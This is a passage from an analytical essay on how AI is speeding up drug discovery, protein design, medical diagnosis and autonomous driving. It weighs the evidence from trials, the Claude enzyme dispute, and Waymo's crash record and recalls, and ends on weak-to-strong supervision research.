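| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | Propose molecules | Biologists test them on proteins and cells |
| Turn it into a promising compound | 1.5 years | Predict which chemical changes will help | Chemists make and test new versions |
| Refine the compound | 2 years | Balance strength against side effects | Researchers test it in cells and animals |
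| Preclinical safety tests | 1 year | Predict some kinds of toxicity | Toxicologists, then regulators |
| Phase 1: safety, in a few people | 1.5 years | Help choose doses | Trial doctors and ethics committees |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works | 2.5 years | Find suitable patients | Doctors compare it with a placebo or another drug |
| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 years | Find patients and clean up data | Doctors and an independent safety board |
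| Approval | 1.5 years | Draft documents | Regulators |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years, of which the first three stages, the discovery work, take 4.5. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would leave nine years and make the process only 1.5 times as fast. Making discovery ten times faster would save 90% as much time as making it instant. If discovery were instant and AI also made the preclinical tests unnecessary, eight years would remain.

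At today's pace, a drug that a powerful AI designed on its first day would reach patients near the end of Amodei's ten years, with no time for a second attempt. His prediction therefore requires much shorter trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so trials need many patients to detect any benefit. For drugs that work very well, he expects trials to take about a year in total.

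The arithmetic supports him on the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, a simple trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the average benefit and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If *s* is 10 points on a symptom scale, a trial needs 400 people per group for a drug that improves symptoms by 2 points, and 100 for one that improves them by 4.

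A very effective drug can still have a rare and serious side effect. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in *n*. Ruling out a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works.

Trials also take longer when a disease develops slowly. Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. The virus was spreading so quickly that Pfizer's trial soon had 170 infections to compare, 162 of them in the placebo group. To test a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy people, researchers would have to wait years for the disease to appear, unless they found an earlier sign that reliably predicted it. Amodei hopes AI will help find such signs, particularly for ageing.

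AI might help more by reducing failures than by saving time. Paul and colleagues' figures suggest that about 12% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Phase 2 is the main obstacle, and only 34% of drugs pass it. If choosing better drug targets doubled that rate, the same number of phase 1 trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter.

There is little sign of this yet. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. We would expect these results if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not at working out which proteins cause a disease, although ten trials are far too few to be sure.

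### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic presented the first result from its new biology laboratory, an enzyme system discovered by Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", who had asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for about 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20.

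A Claude agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme's gene contained a unit that repeated at regular intervals, though nobody had told it to look for this pattern. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The system is found in viruses that infect bacteria, and each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long. Conventional software can miss a new kind of pattern because it sorts genes by features that people specify beforehand.

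The system's function is still unknown. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two follow-up tests. Anthropic's scientists reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, then put the repeats into *E. coli*. Both tests showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but neither showed that the enzyme is active, that it uses those molecules or that the system can edit genes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein as parts of the system.

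Even this claim is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen group says it had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matches its own work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctorate there, told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding" and that he had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private Claude account, according to the CNN report carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He suggests that either information about the work reached the model through its training or people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous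 discovery" implies, and he considers the second more plausible.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against the first possibility. Their records of the session show that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA itself, and they trace this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it unlikely that Claude simply recalled a description of ART. But training on related material could still have made the pattern seem worth reporting. Anthropic could investigate this by searching its training data for Mestre's drafts and by repeating the session with a model whose training ended before he uploaded them.

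The scientists guided the work by choosing the type of enzyme and deciding what to test in the laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. In an earlier version of the announcement, Anthropic describes a way of working in which agents collaborate with people at every step.

Whoever found ART first, the time saved so far is small compared with the time still needed. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine 36 years later, in 2023. If ART turns out to be useful at all, it is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987.

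The search did not change Claude, so AI helped people do research here but did not improve AI. The work is indirectly connected to AI improvement, because earlier versions of Claude had written much of the code Anthropic uses to build its models. The company has also put the people who train Claude in biology on the same team as those who run the experiments, so laboratory results could help train later models.

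### When AI directs the experiments

A protein design is easier to check than an explanation of a protein that evolved. In August 2026, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested whether Claude could design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target as antibodies do, in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. He gave Claude the necessary working knowledge in one long prompt, but let it decide which part of each target to aim for and what the new protein should look like.

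Adaptyv, whose automated laboratory tested the designs, reports that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. The company sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the findings had not been through outside peer review, though two external laboratories tested the proteins. The results are more convincing than a score from a computer simulation because they show whether a real protein attaches to its target. However, Claude still relied on an expert's knowledge, which was included in the prompt. Most binders are also far from being medicines, which have to be safe and last long enough in the body as well.

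A smaller test from the same month shows how hard it is to turn faster analysis into faster research. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a model analysed two sets of chemical measurements in 23 and 19 minutes. It estimated a sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The Next Web reports that a chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour per sample, but that the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of those four days were evidently not spent on analysis, so a laboratory might save as much time by changing how it schedules its work as by analysing samples faster.

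OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to a laboratory run by robots, a project described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the robots could make them, the robots ran the reactions, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reduced the cost to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

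This is much like AlphaEvolve's search over programs, with a laboratory as the evaluator. The process improved a recipe but left GPT-5 unchanged, and people still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. OpenAI also chose a convenient test, because the protein glows, so instruments can quickly measure how much of it a reaction has made. No comparable test can show within a day whether a drug will slow a lung disease. Anthropic acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly, such as mathematics.

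Many laboratory tasks are also hard for robots. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. AI agents can struggle even to gather data on a computer. When Luebbert and her colleagues asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave the agents a conventional program, built by people, for the job.

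Anthropic itself warns that the ability to design helpful proteins could also help someone design harmful ones. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball worries instead that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead governments to ban AI progress in fields such as biomedicine. A rule against AI systems developing their own successors could leave the medical projects described here largely unaffected, because none of them requires this. A broader rule against any use of AI to improve AI would delay the better models these projects depend on.

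### Hypotheses that people had nearly reached

Google's AI co-scientist raised a question similar to the one in the enzyme dispute. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament, then use the winners to develop new hypotheses. The hypotheses' ratings rose as the system spent more computing time on a problem, but the underlying Gemini model did not change, and the ratings came from an AI judge rather than from experiments.

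José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis was that the pieces take tails from different viruses, which the team had spent about ten years establishing and had not yet published. But the team had published part of the answer in 2023, when it showed that these pieces of DNA can take tails from viruses. The co-scientist combined published clues well, which is useful, but it did not do ten years of work in two days, because much of that work had gone into producing the clues.

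In another test, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but many drugs that do this fail in patients.

### An AI-designed drug in patients

Much further along is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually gets worse. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico says it went from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical tests in about 18 months, a third of the 4.5 years in Paul and colleagues' timeline.

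Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to take either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

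That result is encouraging, because lung function normally declines in this disease, but it does not yet prove that the drug works. The 95% confidence interval was 11 to 186 millilitres for the high-dose group and −116 to 76 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 millilitres, with an interval of about −11 to 248, so chance could still explain it. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred in 15 of the 18 high-dose patients and 12 of the 17 on the placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

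Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, but two years passed between the first dose, in mid-2023, and publication. Insilico's AI could not make patients enrol faster. Larger and longer trials are needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

Zasocitinib, a drug further along in trials, is a less clear example of AI design. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the drug had outperformed a placebo in phase 3 trials for psoriasis, a skin disease. The companies that discovered it, Nimbus and Schrödinger, relied heavily on physics-based simulations of molecules, so whether AI designed it depends on how broadly one defines AI. In both cases, software that did not improve itself helped people find a molecule, which doctors then tested in the usual way.

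### Radiologists with AI support

AI can also help patients without any new drug, and the trial evidence for this is much stronger. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two ways of checking mammograms for breast cancer. In the control group, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, an AI system first gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious, but they decided which women to call back.

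*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
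| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for two years. The follow-up matters because finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them does more damage than leaving them alone. If AI had found only more of these harmless tumours, as many dangerous cancers would have appeared between screenings as without it. There were 12% fewer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that AI support was no worse by this measure, but does not show that it was better.

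These radiologists were in the loop, in the sense used for the improvement cycle, because at least one of them read each woman's images before she got a result. AI took over much of the second radiologist's work but none of the first's. The trial had no group with AI reading alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

### Doctors who get used to the help

A doctor checking an AI's work needs the skill to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months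 after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and other things also changed. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. A loss of skill cannot easily explain that, since the AI was there to help. A heavier workload or a change in the patients probably accounts for part of the fall.

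A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it. If the loss of skill is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without the AI or overrule it. AI usually helps while doctors are using it. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without.

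### AI alone against doctors who use it

In some experiments, AI alone does better than doctors who use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

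The doctors evidently failed to benefit from a tool that was better at this task than they were. Some asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case. Others stuck with their first idea when GPT-4 disagreed. If the main problem is how doctors use the tool, training or better software might fix it, and later trials give some support for that. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors and a model assessed each case separately, then the model pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with this help and 75% with conventional resources.

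The gap between AI alone and doctors with AI also depends on the task. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide what to do next for a patient, which often involves weighing risks and the patient's wishes. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

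These trials used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so AI alone would probably score higher today. But the trials would be limited even with a better model, because someone had already examined each patient, asked the right questions and written down the relevant answers, and the researchers had carefully worded the instructions for GPT-4.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people consult language models without a medical expert. When three models received complete descriptions of ten medical situations, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine themselves in these situations and consult either a model or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine. Those who used a model named a relevant condition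 in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the others, partly because they left out important symptoms that a doctor would have known to ask about.

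## Transport: systems trained by other systems, and the people behind them

In medicine, doctors still decide what to do with most of AI's findings, but thousands of taxis in American cities already operate without a driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading service. Its driving software still needs engineers to improve, although other AI systems do much of the training and testing. People decide when to release the software and step in when it fails.

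### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three AI systems. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic looks for faults in its driving. Waymo makes all three from one large model. It adapts that model into a "teacher" for each job, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate each teacher, because the teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

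The Driver improves through two loops. In the inner loop, it practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts on real streets. Suppose a taxi brakes too late behind a cyclist:

1. The Critic finds the episode in the driving logs and flags it.
2. Waymo generates better responses to the same situation, such as slowing earlier, and trains the Driver on them.
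3. The new Driver faces the situation in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. If Waymo's safety process finds no unreasonable risk, the company releases the new version to its cars.

The Simulator is most useful for events that rarely happen on the road. In an example from Waymo (2026), it starts from a recording of a real event and generates the camera and lidar images for an encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.) Engineers can also change the weather or time of day with a text prompt.

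Building all three systems from one model is efficient, but it could give them the same blind spots. If the underlying model is wrong about a type of road closure, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may fail to flag the result. Waymo's description gives no figures for how many faults the Critic misses. Each car does have a separate program that checks every path the Driver proposes.

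Part of the system also learns from Gemini, the language model whose training AlphaEvolve made slightly faster, which forms a thin chain of AI systems improving one another. Gemini's general knowledge helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. But Waymo (2026) found that models of this kind are too slow to control a car in real time and too poor at spatial reasoning to drive on their own, so better language models only partly improve the driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argues that safe deployment takes more than better AI. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since newer rivals hope that smarter models will let them skip its 15 years of work.

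### Learning to drive without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Apple that went much further in replacing people as teachers. The team built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and used it to train a driving program without any examples of human driving.

The program learned by self-play, practising against copies of itself. One small neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user had to reach random destinations on one of eight maps, which the simulator stretched, skewed and flipped. The network gained points for arriving and avoiding collisions, and lost points for running red lights or accelerating too sharply. The simulator gave each road user a different mix of these incentives. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive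 against the traffic. Because no road user could see another's incentives, the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. Most driving is uneventful, so the training method skipped up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments the network could learn most from. In one diagnostic test, an obstacle forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Cars in the far lane sometimes managed to merge after about 3 million km of practice, and every car did after 90 million km.

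Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran the finished network on three public driving tests without further training. It beat the best specialised program on each. In Waymax, which replays scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the one the network was driving, or the scene began with a collision already under way. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the failures so that others could check.

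Scenes in Waymax last only seconds, so the researchers also measured how far the network could drive in GIGAFLOW before an incident. It averaged more than 3 million km, whereas American drivers average one police-recorded crash about every 829,000 km. This does not show that the network drives better than people, because the researchers set every road user in this test to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances. The network was driving among careful copies of itself, while human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, lost or looking at their phones.

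Researchers who hope to run self-driving cars in Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with different software and a modified training process. Their models did not reach its performance, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). This suggests that GIGAFLOW's result depends on details that are hard to copy, though the attempt was not a strict replication.

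### What simulation leaves out

GIGAFLOW gave its driving programs the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, even in rain and glare. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left this problem out, and that nobody can claim such programs work on real roads without testing them there. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to programs that receive images instead of coordinates, but the images still come from a simulator.

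Self-play also leaves out real people. Two copies of a program might learn to pass through a narrow gap at speed because each reacts exactly as the other expects, but a human driver might brake halfway through. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would.

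Even a little data from human drivers can help train driving programs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares programs trained with and without human examples. The table shows their collision rates among simulated cars that follow a standard set of driving rules.

| Maps used in training | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
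| 100 | 34.6% | 22.4% | 25.5% |

With 100 maps, half an hour of human driving cut collisions by about a third, and three hours helped slightly less. Variety of roads mattered more. With 1,000 maps and no human driving, the collision rate was 10.1%, and with 50,000 maps it was 7.6%. Even 7.6% is far too high for a real street, though the tests are presumably harder than an ordinary trip.

Developers could rely more on simulation if they knew how closely it matched real driving. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a self-driving company, scores its simulator 99.7% for realism, using its own method of comparing simulated drives with real ones. Other companies do not share similar measurements. Waymo says only that its simulator outperforms everything so far on its internal benchmarks.

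Waymo also says that no amount of simulation can replace miles driven entirely by the software. Even test drives with an employee at the wheel are not enough, because other people may behave differently around a car with no one in the driver's seat. The outer loop corrects for this by feeding real encounters back into training. Because it can do so only after an encounter has happened, members of the public take part in finding some of the faults.

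PlusAI (2026) also uses self-play to train software for freight lorries, and a separate safety layer screens the proposed paths for collisions. This description of the design does not establish that the lorries crash less, deliver faster or burn less fuel.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers, using a method from its peer-reviewed research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

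The Waymo crash data come from reports operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on every type of road except freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police.

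The table uses Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
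| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had a little over 1,000. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates imply about 3 instead of 58, a 95% reduction with an interval of about 85% to 99%.

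Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The differences between cities are due as much to the human benchmark as to the cars, since the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are fairly similar. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

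The human group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be a harder standard. Insurance claims from 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re analysed with Waymo, partly address this problem. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap, but nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers alone.

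Outsiders have checked some of Waymo's safety claims. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators instead of relying on mileage. Its results fit Waymo's, but the mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's own analysis of federal data shows the company's crash rate per mile falling.

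Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The data do leave out some important things. Waymo has not driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone, and it excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, and such driving brought Waymo's best-known failures to light.

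### When a car asks for help

Waymo's cars can contact a remote assistance agent, an employee or contractor who answers questions about a confusing scene. The car still does the driving. The crash record includes trips on which agents helped, so it measures the cars and their support staff together.

A human agent's wrong answer can make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use such agents.

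In other cases, staff do things that a car cannot do well alone. Later that month, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact.

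Remote help is hardest to provide when many cars need it at once. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, one of several failures listed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 taxis, each taxi asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight agents are busy. If the traffic lights fail and every taxi asks once every five minutes, the company needs 100 agents, or the cars have to wait in the road.

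### Releases, repairs and recalls

Waymo tests new driving software against its own safety criteria before releasing it. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Manufacturers certify that they meet its standards, and the agency investigates when something seems wrong.

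In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The report prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation the next month. Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a pupil was still in the road.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's recall papers on the cause. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could therefore classify a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Both aims were reasonable, but the software sometimes gave the wrong one priority. The fault affected versions from 20 August until a release on 5 November, and Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 17 November.

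The update did not end the problem. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with flashing lights for nearly a minute, the school district's police chief says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating until it fixed the fault, but the company refused and said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. Waymo filed a recall that month. Because Waymo owns its fleet, a recall mostly means a software update and a legal record, but regulators can use that record to check the repair.

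In November 2026, NHTSA opened a probe into school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said its fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo's cars have had repeated problems with freeway construction zones. The company stopped freeway trips in May 2026 and issued a recall in June, after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed freeways. It resumed freeway trips in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans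 Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country and filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One covers closed freeway lanes, a problem the company was still working to fix, and the other covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand.

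Staff can sometimes limit a danger before they can fix its cause. After an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. These changes directed the cars away from places where they might fail, but did not train them to recognise deep water. In May, Waymo had to suspend service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

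### Driving alone and improving alone

The crash record is the best evidence in any of these fields that an AI system may do dangerous work without a person at the controls. It covers hundreds of millions of miles driven among real people, and the gap from human drivers is too large for chance or modest errors in the benchmark to explain. But the record covers only surface streets in a handful of cities with little snow, and a service supported by remote agents and engineers.

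The same record gives little reason to let driving software improve without engineers. It combines data from many software versions, all of which went through Waymo's release process, so it includes no cars that received unsupervised updates.

Road data also arrive too slowly to judge most updates. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.9 million a week, and had roughly one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles, which is about one every 23 weeks across the fleet. The faulty school-bus software was on the road for 11 weeks before the first corrected release. An update that doubled the risk of serious injury could easily be released and replaced without any visible change in the figures. Less severe injury crashes happen two or three times a week, so a doubling would be visible within a month or two, but an update that made cars pass school buses might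 not show up in crash data at all.

Whoever approves an update must therefore rely mainly on simulations and test drives, and judge whether these resemble the streets closely enough. The school-bus and freeway repairs show that engineers also misjudge this, so an automated process could match them without being perfect. A swap test could compare Waymo's engineers with an automated version of its loop, giving both the same starting software and budget. Safety drivers could then try each side's update in situations that neither had used for training. Neither Waymo's description of its training loop nor its crash data includes such a comparison.

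## What human judgement adds, and where it fails

Waymo's engineers use judgement to decide whether a test resembles real driving, and AI researchers use it to decide whether to believe an experiment. Automated researchers now outperform people on some problems that a computer can score, but they have done badly on research that it cannot score. People are often poor at supervising machines, though, so a person in the loop will not necessarily catch mistakes.

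### Problems with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which people and agents worked on the same problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

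share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

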